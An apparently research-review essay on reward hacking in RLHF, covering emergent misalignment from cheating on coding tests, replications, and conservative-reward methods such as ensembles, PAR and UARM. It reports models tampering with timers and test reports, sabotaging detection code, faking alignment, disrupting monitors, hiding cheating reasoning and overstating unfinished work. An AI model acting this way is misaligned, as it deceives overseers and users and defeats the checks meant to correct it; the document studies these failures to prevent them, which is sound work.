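A policy that learns to exploit one reward may also start to misbehave elsewhere. Researchers call such broad effects of narrow training emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after fine-tuning language models on insecure code. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on coding tasks can also cause it.

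The researchers taught a pretrained model about several exploits, either by training it on synthetic documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. The exploits included exiting with a success code before the tests ran, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a file that changes the test report to "passed". The model then went through reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where these exploits worked, and it learned to use them.

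The researchers next gave the model tasks unrelated to passing tests. When they asked about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear better aligned than it was. When it worked on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Other evaluations tested whether it would disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague. Safety training with human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. The synthetic documents had no such effect before reinforcement learning, which suggests that the cheating caused the misbehavior.

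Preventing the cheating also prevented the spread of misalignment, and safety training on a wider range of tasks helped. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, the likely reason for the drop is that training then never rewards the model for disregarding what its developers want.

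Inoculation prompting complicates the safety case, because if a sentence in the prompt removes most of the harm, a developer can leave the flawed reward as it is. But inoculation may not work reliably. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in March 2026, using open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They found no clear benefit from inoculation, and the highest rates of misbehavior on two of their tests came from runs that used it.

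Their other results were also weaker than Anthropic's. The models often learned to cheat, but how far misalignment spread varied a lot between models and tests. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials and disrupted monitoring in only 4%. With a different random seed, it framed the colleague in 39%. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues suspect their models memorized the three exploits instead of learning a general habit of cheating.

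They also varied the KL penalty, the older safeguard against overoptimization. The models learned to cheat with most of the penalty strengths they tried. In the few runs compared most closely, a stronger penalty led models to reason as if they were solving the problem honestly and then cheat. If this result holds up in more runs, keeping a policy close to its starting point can make its exploits harder to notice.

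Training a model on some exploits can also make it more likely to use exploits it was not trained on. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, fine-tuning on coding exploits had this effect on OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models whether or not the prompt asked for exploits. Qwen models showed the effect only when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

### From coding exploits to learned preferences

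These exploits took advantage of flaws in unit tests, which an ensemble of reward models can't fix. The results support conservative reward models only to the extent that exploiting a learned reward has similar effects.

One reason for doubt is that the spread may depend on how the model sees itself. Golechha and colleagues think that a model goes from seeing itself as doing bad things to seeing itself as bad. A model that exits a program before the tests run has plainly cheated, but a policy that pads its answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher may never have represented this as wrong. In that case, it has no bad self-image to generalize from. Flattery and confident false claims fall in between.

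A policy can exploit a learned reward while hiding that it is doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model that exploits systematic biases in RLHF reward models and conceals this objective. But it was trained to do both, so it shows only that the combination is possible.

Other experiments more closely resemble training with a flawed reward model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reasoning models trained with graders that rewarded incorrect answers in narrow fields, and misalignment spread beyond those fields. The models were trained only to maximize the reward, with no misaligned text to copy. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026), Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in open models with a language model as the grader,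 even when the reward seemed harmless. Still, a grader set up to reward wrong answers does so throughout training, while an overoptimized reward model overrates bad answers only in some cases. These experiments don't show how many such cases it takes for misalignment to spread.

Puri and Prakash looked for emergent misalignment in the reward model. They fine-tuned a strong open reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice with the labels reversed, so that the harmful answer counted as better. Before fine-tuning, the model preferred the sound answer in every test pair. Afterwards, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% to 97% of pairs from other fields, but its score on a standard benchmark fell by only about five points. A reward model can therefore have broad errors that are easy to miss.

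Such errors do not necessarily make a policy equally bad. Puri and Prakash also trained language models directly on the same pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. After this training, one Llama model assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in roughly 70% of test pairs. But none of the DPO models' 800 answers to open-ended questions was misaligned.

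Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 skipped hard parts of a task, claimed to have finished and oversold the result. This happened mostly on large tasks that a program can't easily check, where developers have to rely on learned or human judgment for the reward. The post suggests that the main cause is probably poor grading of such tasks in training. It also predicts that the problem will hurt safety research more than capabilities research, because more safety work is hard to check. These are one researcher's impressions from unusually demanding use, and the cause is a guess. If the guess is right, better learned rewards would address misbehavior that users already encounter.

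### A present-day case of an older worry

Models may also know full well what the user wants and cheat anyway. The 2025 forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* collects examples. In one, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model copied the reference solution's output and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. It later tampered with the timer.

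One commenter under the post argues that fixing such behavior is "highly analogous" to solving the most frightening outer alignment problems in future systems. Outer alignment means giving a system an objective that matches what people want. The fear is that a much more capable system will understand exactly where its objective differs from what people want and pursue the objective anyway, in ways nobody can detect. A model that knows the user wants a faster program but rigs the timer has the same problem on a scale researchers can study.

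The argument assumes that the model knows it is acting against the user's wishes. Rogero reproduces results from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) in which cheating occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, in 95% with an instruction to use only methods the task's designer likely intended, and still in 70% with an instruction not to reward hack. Ignorance of the user's wishes explains these results poorly. But Thaman (2026), whom Rogero also quotes, found explicit reasoning behind 72% of exploits in a benchmark and took this to suggest that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A model that believes its exploits are legitimate isn't knowingly defying the user, so the analogy fits it less well.

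The commenter concedes that current models differ from the feared ones in that people can still spot most exploits in code if they try hard enough, and that current models probably aren't deliberately dishonest and would likely admit to cheating if pressed.

Both differences have shrunk. OpenAI overlooked the exploits in its own software system for two months. Redwood Research found that Opus usually admitted to unfinished work or cheating as soon as someone asked, but rarely volunteered it. Its write-ups also misled other models that reviewed the work, and Opus sometimes typed a required statement that it had completed the task when it hadn't.

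The commenter advises researchers outside the labs to look for remedies that don't need a signal about which responses are exploits, because these could still work when people can no longer tell. For example, one could ask the model whether it cheated and give it a low reward if it says yes. Ensembles partly qualify because their members can disagree about an exploit that nobody has labeled. But ensembles don't use the information held by the policy, so an error shared by their members can go unnoticed even when that information would reveal it.

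Another commenter doubts that a principled, unsupervised remedy is possible without assumptions about the structure of the exploits. Using an ensemble means assuming that exploits lie where its members disagree.

### Quick fixes and sounder ones

Companies have commercial reasons to reduce reward hacking, but *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* warns that less scrupulous researchers at these companies may settle for quick fixes, such as training away visible cheating without checking whether hidden cheating also disappears. Outside researchers with strong evidence for a sounder method could persuade companies to use it instead.

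The worry has some support, since OpenAI researchers found that penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. Anthropic seems to rely more on a sounder approach, which is to remove the opportunity to cheat. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Anthropic researcher Sara Price as saying that the company's main defense has been "strengthening environments".

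A conservative reward could be either kind of fix, depending on whether it stops the exploitation or only shifts it toward shared errors. Researchers outside the leading labs can test which happens. The post concedes that many valuable experiments on reward hacking need reinforcement learning on a scale that only those labs can afford, but most of the ensemble experiments so far used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Their results may not hold for much larger models.

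### Reward hacking and scheming

Some safety researchers think that most reward hacking has little to do with the ways severe misalignment would arise, and that scheming deserves more study. A scheming model has aims of its own and behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Developers have a chance to correct cheating that users notice, but they would get no such warning from successful scheming.

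A commenter on the post replied that deceptive reward hacking is already a form of scheming. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning pushes models to cheat, developers add monitoring and checks, and the models will sometimes get around them. The clearest examples would be lying to a weaker grader, or taking an unintended shortcut and disabling the mechanism that would have caught it. The post's author agreed that reward hacking and scheming overlap, and edited the text. He added that, in some domains, strong enough monitoring might make it impossible to reward hack without scheming.

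The reply succeeds partly by definition. A model can lie to a grader for the reward on one task without wanting power, so a fuller answer needs evidence that rewarding exploits makes power-seeking schemers more likely. *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* asserts that it does, and a Redwood Research post suggests how this could happen. Flawed rewards reinforce cheating in training, while developers favor training methods whose models behave well in actual use. Together these favor models that cheat in training and look good outside it, and schemers are one such type. The same post attributes current misbehavior to learned habits rather than coherent hidden goals. The deceptive reasoning in Anthropic's experiment is better evidence for the link, but Anthropic trained those models in environments known to be exploitable.

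If the link between cheating and scheming is real, conservative rewards make scheming less likely to develop because cheating earns less reward. They wouldn't expose a model that already schemes, because it would give good answers during training and every reward model in the ensemble would correctly score them highly.

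## The view that these methods mainly let training go further

A developer who only wanted to keep a policy from exploiting its reward model could stop training well before quality is likely to peak, or use a strong KL penalty. Both options give up quality that longer training might have reached. A conservative reward could recover some of that quality, which is why some people count it as capability work.

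The peak of the 2022 curves marks the point beyond which more reinforcement learning isn't worthwhile. On this view, anything that moves the peak further out is a scaling method, like a larger reward model or more comparison data, even if its inventors describe it differently.

The methods' inventors often reason this way. Coste and colleagues report that the gains from an ensemble add to the gains from a larger reward model. Without the ensemble, they needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimization, and performance suffered. Eisenstein and colleagues write that they want a policy to move away from its starting point when they can be confident that this improves the reward. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, criticize an earlier safeguard for best-of-n sampling because it kept the selected responses so close to the model's usual ones that extra samples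 helped too little.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the only reliable way known to measure a reward model's robustness is to see how long a policy can train against it before reward hacking begins. Their main claim is that policies could train for three times as many steps against their reward models as against ordinary ones.

Bukharin and colleagues also found that uncertainty barely predicts quality until a policy is heavily optimized for reward. The correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05 for ordinary responses and −0.70 for responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the two models. A developer who trains lightly would therefore gain little from an uncertainty penalty, which the researchers suspect might just add noise.

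### Work that capability teams would do anyway

In a short 2026 forum post, Bronson Schoen argued that reward hacking is increasingly a capabilities problem. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. According to the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he spends much of his time reading the unedited reasoning that models produce during reinforcement learning at leading labs.

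His post addresses the "ten people on the inside", a phrase for the few safety-minded employees that a company in a hurry might have. He thinks they should work on problems that capability teams, whose job is to make models more capable, won't solve on their own. He also thinks people considering joining a lab for safety reasons should ask whether they could do such work there. Reward hacking is his main example of a problem that capability teams would solve anyway. Companies have a commercial motive to fix it, since customers have little use for a coding model that fakes its test results.

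Schoen warns safety staff against the approach he expects companies to take by default, which is to find bad behavior, fix the training environment or train the behavior away, and repeat until the evaluations show no problems. He doesn't tell them to drop the subject, and he names inoculation prompting as research that companies might not have done for capability reasons. It fits that description because it improves a model's behavior elsewhere without stopping the cheating.

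Schoen's advice applies less clearly to conservative rewards. An uncertainty penalty can discourage an exploit before anyone has seen it, so developers don't have to wait for a visible failure and then patch it. But the penalty also raises the gold reward, which any capability team would want. Someone following Schoen's advice would leave routine ensemble tuning to others and perhaps look for exploits that raters like, because fixing those would never show up as an improvement in an ordinary quality score.

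The argument is about where a few people can add the most, and it rests on a prediction about companies that the post doesn't support with data. It also doesn't imply that the work is harmful. If capability teams would soon have built the same penalty, a safety researcher who builds it first adds little to safety but also does little to speed up capabilities. The charge that conservative rewards advance capabilities holds only if the problem would have stayed unsolved for some time without this research.

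### Specification gaming as a brake

A commenter on the post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* makes a case for that assumption. In the post, the researcher Steven Byrnes responds to an essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton. He agrees that powerful future AI will consist of reinforcement learning agents but strongly disputes that anyone already knows how to make them safe. The commenter asks whether developers will have to solve specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, before such agents can become extremely capable, and leans toward yes.

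The commenter's main evidence is the history of reinforcement learning. AlphaZero became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, and a win can't be faked under the rules of those games. The commenter thinks mathematics is similar. But in programming, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to cheat after what the commenter considers little reinforcement learning.

The comment then describes a hypothetical company that uses a million AI researchers to automate their own research. The company has patched earlier models' cheating without solving the underlying problem. Its AI researchers write papers that look good but are unsound, produce code that earns reward but doesn't work, and game every benchmark. Capabilities stop growing until someone finds a lasting fix.

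The commenter calls this an optimistic story because the company would have to develop alignment tools to make any progress. People who want slower progress can accept the premise and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. If specification gaming holds capabilities back, fixing it would let them advance faster. For these people, the worst case would be a partial fix that lets training continue without making the resulting system safe. An ensemble whose members still share errors could be such a fix.

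Byrnes doubts that reward hacking would keep holding back AI development. When an agent's work disappoints developers, they adjust the reward, and he expects this to keep working. If no measurable reward is good enough, a person can press a reward button only once a plan has clearly worked. This makes rewards rare, but he thinks any system that deserves to be called generally intelligent will have to learn from rare rewards anyway. If people never notice that the work is bad, the company can still sell it.

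The commenter replies that human graders are slow and expensive, and that a system that depends on them can't safely go far beyond what human experts can judge. Byrnes answers that an ordinary person could grade an AI that receives $100,000 and earns its reward only if it turns the money into $1 billion and then passes a year of checks for foul play. The commenter responds that an AI able to do this could probably also seize the button, so developers would have to solve much of specification gaming before they could run it.

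Byrnes and the commenter disagree partly because they have different examples in mind. Byrnes points out that a language model optimized hard against a reward model with no KL penalty may end up printing one word over and over, which is useless but not dangerous. He is more worried about agents that pursue an unintended goal with great skill and could stay profitable for a long time. The commenter concedes having ignored that case.

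Reward hacking most plausibly holds back training when it makes the output useless, because customers see the damage and the developer has to stop. The winning answer about a tornado in the 2022 experiment was a failure of this kind. The members of an ensemble are also most likely to disagree about strange text like this. Skillful exploits are less likely to slow a company down, although Redwood Research's impression that models cut corners mostly on large, difficult tasks suggests that such exploits already limit how useful the models are.

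A company can also decide to stop training because a model misbehaves. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes a writer who had heard from people in the data industry that Anthropic's pause in reinforcement learning had led it to pause purchases of training data. Even if this hearsay is true, the pause in training was a decision about risk, and a method that raises the gold reward wouldn't necessarily have changed that decision.

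### What the papers count as success

Most papers about conservative rewards measure how good the responses are, whereas one might expect them to count how often policies cheat if the work were mainly about safety. In two papers from 2026, the claim of less reward hacking is based on measurements only loosely related to it.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) trained Llama policies against reward models that had been made more robust with adversarial examples. These policies drifted less from their starting point than policies trained against the original reward model, and a language model judge preferred their responses. The paper describes these results as "consistent with reduced reward hacking", which is fair, but the judge compared responses and didn't check them for reward hacking.

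*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of GRPO that gives less weight to responses whose reward is uncertain. The abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments test only how accurately the reward model predicts ratings for the half of the test examples where it is most confident. The paper reports no policy training and lists it as future work in its limitations section.

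| Paper | Year | Headline result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | 2023 | Gold reward as KL divergence grows | Quality |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | 2023 | Reward from a larger model and win rate | Quality, with a separate look at specific hacks |
| Zhang, Ton and colleagues | 2024 | Win rate as judged by GPT-4 and people | Quality |
| Bukharin and colleagues | 2025 | Training steps before hacking sets in | Stability |
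| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* | 2026 | Preference of a language-model judge and drift per token | Quality and stability |
| Yu and colleagues | 2026 | Correct answers as samples increase to 512 | Quality |
| Pan and colleagues | 2026 | Accuracy of the reward model's most confident predictions | Neither, since no policy was trained |

No paper in the table reports a count of hacking behavior as its main result. Eisenstein and colleagues come closest, analyzing hacks that persisted when they used ensembles, such as overlong summaries and formulaic answers. Bukharin and colleagues count how often an adversary can find a bad response that a reward model overrates. A policy could exploit these errors, but it may find few of them in ordinary training.

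The pattern follows largely from how the field defines its problem. A single curve of the gold reward shows both that a method prevented overoptimization and that it produced better responses. Coste and colleagues claim both in one sentence of their abstract. To count hacks, someone must know in advance what they look like, whereas a gold model can score large numbers of responses quickly.

The table is poor evidence of motive, because a researcher who cared only about safety would probably use the gold reward too. Titles are inconclusive too. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) names the safety problem, while *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) puts stability in its main title and detecting and mitigating reward hacking in its subtitle. Stability matters to engineers because failed runs waste compute, and to safety researchers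 because instability often means that the policy has found an exploit. The table also can't show how a method changes a policy's behavior, because a gold reward combines honesty, style and skill into one number.

### New abilities and better use of old ones

A well-aligned model would also earn a high gold reward. If a policy stops padding its answers and addresses the question, the gold reward rises even though the policy has learned nothing new. People who worry about faster progress usually use "capability" to mean being able to do something the model couldn't do before.

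The experiment by Yu and colleagues cleanly separates preventing reward hacking from extending training, because it never changes the language model. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and let a reward model pick one. To make the choice more conservative, they trained a small second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When the prediction is far off, the response is probably unusual, so their method subtracts the prediction error from the response's score.

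In one of their examples, the model had to work out how many rodents a pet shop had. It could already write a correct solution, but the flawed reward model ranked that solution 976th out of 1,000 responses. With the penalty, the same solution ranked first.

Yu and colleagues got the best results on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by using the penalty alone and ignoring the reward model's score. The improvement came from choosing ordinary-looking responses over those a failing reward model overrated. It would be odd to call this a gain in capability, although the paper presents its method as a way to benefit from more compute.

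Reinforcement learning does change the model, which makes the distinction harder to draw. If the starting model answers a question correctly with probability p, a policy that always answers it correctly must have a KL divergence from the starting model of at least log(1/p) on that question. This is 6.2 nats if the starting model is correct once in 500 attempts. In the earlier best-of-n example, halving β moved the peak from 2 nats to 8. Two nats are enough to make an answer reliable if the starting model gives it about one time in 7, and 8 nats are enough if it gives it about one time in 3,000. These are best cases, because some of the divergence goes into changes of style.

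An ability the model strictly had all along would still seem new to a user who would never draw 3,000 samples and couldn't pick out the right one. So wherever a conservative reward lets training make very rare successes reliable, the scaling view holds even if the ability isn't strictly new.

Training further doesn't always produce better responses, though. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, the hardened reward models produced policies that were preferred even though they had moved less from their starting point. A model may also lose some of its abilities with more reinforcement learning, and Byrnes remarks in passing that RLHF makes models dumber.

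A direct test of new ability would be to check whether a policy trained longer against a conservative reward can solve problems that the starting model fails even in thousands of attempts. The main results in the table don't include such a test, so they don't show how much of the added quality is new ability.

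## How much further training can run with a conservative reward

A conservative reward can produce a better policy with the same amount of optimization (prevention), and it can make more optimization worthwhile (extension). Most published results mix the two effects, but the 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling separates them.

### Splitting the gain in two

In that formula, R = d(α − βd), R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence. β is again the coefficient that bends the curve down, not the weight of a KL penalty. As a hypothetical example, suppose α is 1 and a conservative reward halves β from 0.25 to 0.125.

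| Optimization | Gold reward with β = 0.25 | Gold reward with β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 4, about 150 samples | 1.0 (the peak) | 1.5 |
| KL of 16, about 24 million samples | 0 | 2.0 (the peak) |

A developer who keeps drawing 150 samples gains 0.5, all from prevention. Continuing to the new peak adds another 0.5 through extension but takes about 160,000 times as many samples.

The split is even only because β was halved. If a method divides β by k, the peak gold reward becomes k times as high, and prevention accounts for 1/k of the total gain. A method that cuts β by a tenth therefore delivers 90% of its gain without further optimization, while one that cuts β to a quarter delivers only 25% without it. Prevention can at most double the gold reward at the old peak, because the reward there would be αd if β were zero, which is twice the original value. The formula sets no such limit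 on the gain from extension.

In reinforcement learning, small improvements to the reward model also help mostly by preventing reward hacking rather than by allowing longer training. In the earlier example, a 10% cut in β raised the best gold reward by roughly a quarter, and more than three quarters of that gain is available without training past the old stopping point.

The zero in the table means that a plain policy trained to a KL of 16 has lost everything it gained. The conservative reward's advantage is 2.0 if the policies are compared at that point, but only 1.0 if the plain policy stops at its peak. Papers often compare final scores, so the improvements they report can include losses that early stopping would have avoided.

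### Keeping quality from falling

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They followed the 2022 design but used open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. The proxies learned from pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Human raters often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so the researchers flipped 25% of the labels in one version of the data. They compared each five-member ensemble with the average result of optimizing against its members one at a time.

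"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tested best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean eventually lowered the gold reward, but using its minimum or a variance penalty did not.

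These comparisons hold the number of samples fixed, so they measure prevention, including the recovery of losses that a plain run could have avoided by stopping earlier. They can't measure extension, because the curves for the two conservative rules had not turned down by 12,500 samples. Extending the curves much further would have taken a lot of compute. Sampling and scoring 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours, and at that rate the 24 million samples per prompt in the example above would take about 1.4 million GPU-hours.

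Some of the benefit comes from averaging rather than caution. With the largest reward models, best-of-n responses selected using the ensemble's mean reward beat those selected using a single model 72.3% of the time, and adding the variance penalty raised this only to 73.8%. The penalty seemed to matter more in PPO, where the win rate was 56.2% without it and 63.1% with it, although each figure had a standard deviation of more than three points.

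The main PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped the decline in performance without any notable drawback. With a single reward model, this took a weight of 0.2, and the resulting policy was clearly worse than one trained on an ensemble with the smaller weight.

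A developer can't easily avoid overoptimization by choosing a better single reward model. In the runs with clean labels, the only ensemble member that did not lead to overoptimization had the highest validation loss.

Coste and colleagues also extended some runs to 10,000 steps, with noisy labels and the small KL penalty. The ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level, and the researchers concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. The policy trained more than three times as long without getting worse, but it didn't keep improving, so the plateau is evidence that ensembles prevent reward hacking rather than extend useful training. The KL penalty also makes a plateau likely, because it gives the training objective a fixed optimum at a limited distance from the starting model.

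Some evidence suggests that the benefit of ensembles grows with training. Policies learned more slowly from the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, so the researchers doubled those runs to 6,000 steps. The gap between ensembles and single models then became clearer.

The sample answers illustrate the improvement. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model names Seattle-Tacoma and then repeats that it is a major hub until it reaches the length limit. The policy trained with the variance penalty doesn't get stuck, but it places the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, who studied larger models, found the protection less complete.

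A reward can also resist exploitation without any estimate of uncertainty. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which replaces the reward model's score r with

1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of a response that the starting model gave to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that the policy's response beats the starting model's. It is 0.993 for a lead of five points and 0.99995 for a lead of ten. An exploit that widens the lead from five points to ten therefore earns less than 0.01 in extra reward. This works even when every member of an ensemble would overrate the exploit equally, but a real improvement of the same size earns just as little.

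Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on about 33,000 prompts and compared PAR with seven other safeguards. A language model then judged each trained policy against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, with a correction for response length. The policy trained on the plain reward won only 0.1% of these comparisons, so training had made it far worse than the starting model. PAR won 70.8%, and rescaling rewards by their running minimum and maximum won 67.0%. WARM, which averages the weights of five reward models into one network, won 60.7%. None of the methods penalized disagreement between reward models, so the comparison doesn't show whether bounding the reward works better than an uncertainty penalty.

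A safeguard helps more when training on the plain reward would have failed. On a second dataset, training on the plain reward drove a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's win rate to zero, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also collapsed. PAR kept both stable. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't collapse with either reward, and PAR made much less difference there.

PAR also gives developers a sign of when to stop training, which they usually lack. In these experiments, the training reward leveled off while the win rate was still high, so a developer could stop when the reward curve, which training produces anyway, flattens.

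### Whether the peak gets higher

Fu and colleagues list as a limitation that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint. They describe its main advantage as keeping the policy good for a longer stretch of training, so by their account PAR mostly prevents reward hacking.

Yu and colleagues report both best and final accuracy for their best-of-n method, which penalizes unusual-looking responses, so their results are more informative about the split than most. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

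| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty adds 9.6 points at 512 samples. But using the reward model alone and stopping at its best number of samples would have avoided a loss of 7.8 points. When each method uses its best number of samples, the penalty adds 3.3 points on GSM8K, 0.8 on MATH-500 and 1.2 on BigBench-Hard, and the confidence intervals overlap on the last two. On BigBench-Hard, stopping early with the reward model alone beats the combined method at 512 samples by 17.3 to 11.0.

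This comparison somewhat understates the penalty's benefit. Finding the best number of samples requires test questions with known answers, and a developer without them in the relevant domain may use too many samples. The final scores are the more realistic comparison for that developer.

Some of the 3.3-point gain on GSM8K may already be present at the number of samples where the plain reward model does best, in which case that part doesn't come from using more samples. The summary table doesn't show where accuracy peaks. Yu and colleagues describe accuracy with the penalty as rising steadily with more samples, but in their table it ends 1.5 points below its best, a much smaller decline than without the penalty.

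In one of their control experiments, a crude penalty limited the damage from too much optimization but made the best result slightly worse. The small network behind the penalty had to predict the features of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's. At a penalty weight of 0.8, this version raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.2% to 74.9% but lowered the best accuracy from 78.9% to 78.1%. With the reward model's own features and the same weight, accuracy at 512 samples was 81.0% and the best accuracy was 82.1%. Raising the best accuracy seems to require an estimate that can distinguish responses the reward model misjudges from those that are merely unusual.

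*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why a more selective penalty could allow further training. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting model even where the reward model has plenty of training data. The paper's method instead checks each token of a response against a model of the text on which the reward model trained. It assigns the lowest possible value to any token that could not have come next in such text. In theory, a policy that avoids those tokens gets the same values as in ordinary training.

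To test this idea, Dai and colleagues paired responses from various stages of training with the starting model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with only supported tokens, close to its accuracy on ordinary test data. It agreed on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported tokens, where guessing would give 50%. A policy might therefore move far from its starting point and still receive fairly accurate rewards, as long as it stays within familiar text. Dai and colleagues say they want looser distance limits and broader exploration, so extending training is one of their aims. However, the proxy still disagrees with the gold model on about one supported pair in four, and optimization tends to push the policy toward such mistakes.

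### Adapting the reward to GRPO

GRPO can undo a conservative reward because it divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group. Suppose three responses score five points above the reference and a fourth, an exploit, scores ten above. PAR shrinks the gap between the exploit and the other three to less than 0.01, but the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. The advantages are therefore about −0.6 for the three responses and 1.7 for the exploit, the same as with the plain scores. Fu and colleagues found that PAR had a smaller effect under GRPO. They attribute this to GRPO having no critic for extreme rewards to destabilize, but the division probably contributes.

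Pan and colleagues change the advantage itself. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), trains the reward model to predict a range of possible ratings and uses held-out data to set how wide the range must be. It converts the width into a noise variance vᵢ for each response. It then subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards, which leaves an estimate s² of the real variation in quality. The new advantage is

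s²/(s² + vᵢ) · (rᵢ − μ)/s,

where μ is the group's mean reward. The first factor is close to 1 for a response with a reliable reward and close to 0 for one with a very uncertain reward.

The earlier group had three honest responses with a reward of 1 and an exploit with a reward of 3. If the noise variance is 0.05 for each honest response and 1.5 for the exploit, subtracting the average noise of about 0.41 from the group's variance of 0.75 leaves an s² of about 0.34. The exploit's advantage falls from 1.7 to about 0.5, but the honest responses' advantages go from −0.6 to about −0.75, because dividing by the smaller s magnifies their distance from the mean.

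The formula cannot reverse the sign of an advantage, because it multiplies by a positive number and the mean still includes the exploit's inflated score. Training therefore continues to favor the exploit, which a large enough penalty on the reward itself would prevent. The formula shrinks advantages more in groups where every score is uncertain. When the average noise exceeds the observed variance, s² and all the advantages drop to almost zero, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt.

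Pan and colleagues tested the reward model's most confident predictions on three datasets of rated responses. UARM explained 54.3% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79.4% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing methods explained 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5%. Without an uncertainty estimate, predictions for a random half explained 35.7%, 56.3% and 85.0%.

So confidence is informative on this data, and UARM measures it slightly better than the alternatives. But accurate predictions on a fixed test set are not yet evidence that UARM prevents reward hacking or lets training run further. The researchers also set the interval widths using data that resembles the reward model's training data, and they warn that the estimates may become less reliable if the policy drifts far from it. Extending training would require the estimates to stay reliable under that drift.

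### How much the comparison data can support

Even a method that made perfect use of the human comparisons could improve the policy only so much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate this limit for an idealized setting. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far, in nats, the policy may move from its starting point.

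Their model makes several strong assumptions:

- Every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
- Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, independently of its quality.
- Someone chooses the M pairs to compare without knowing the rewards or which responses later prompts will make relevant.
- The starting policy picks relevant responses with no regard to their quality.

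Under these assumptions, no policy can improve on the starting one by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

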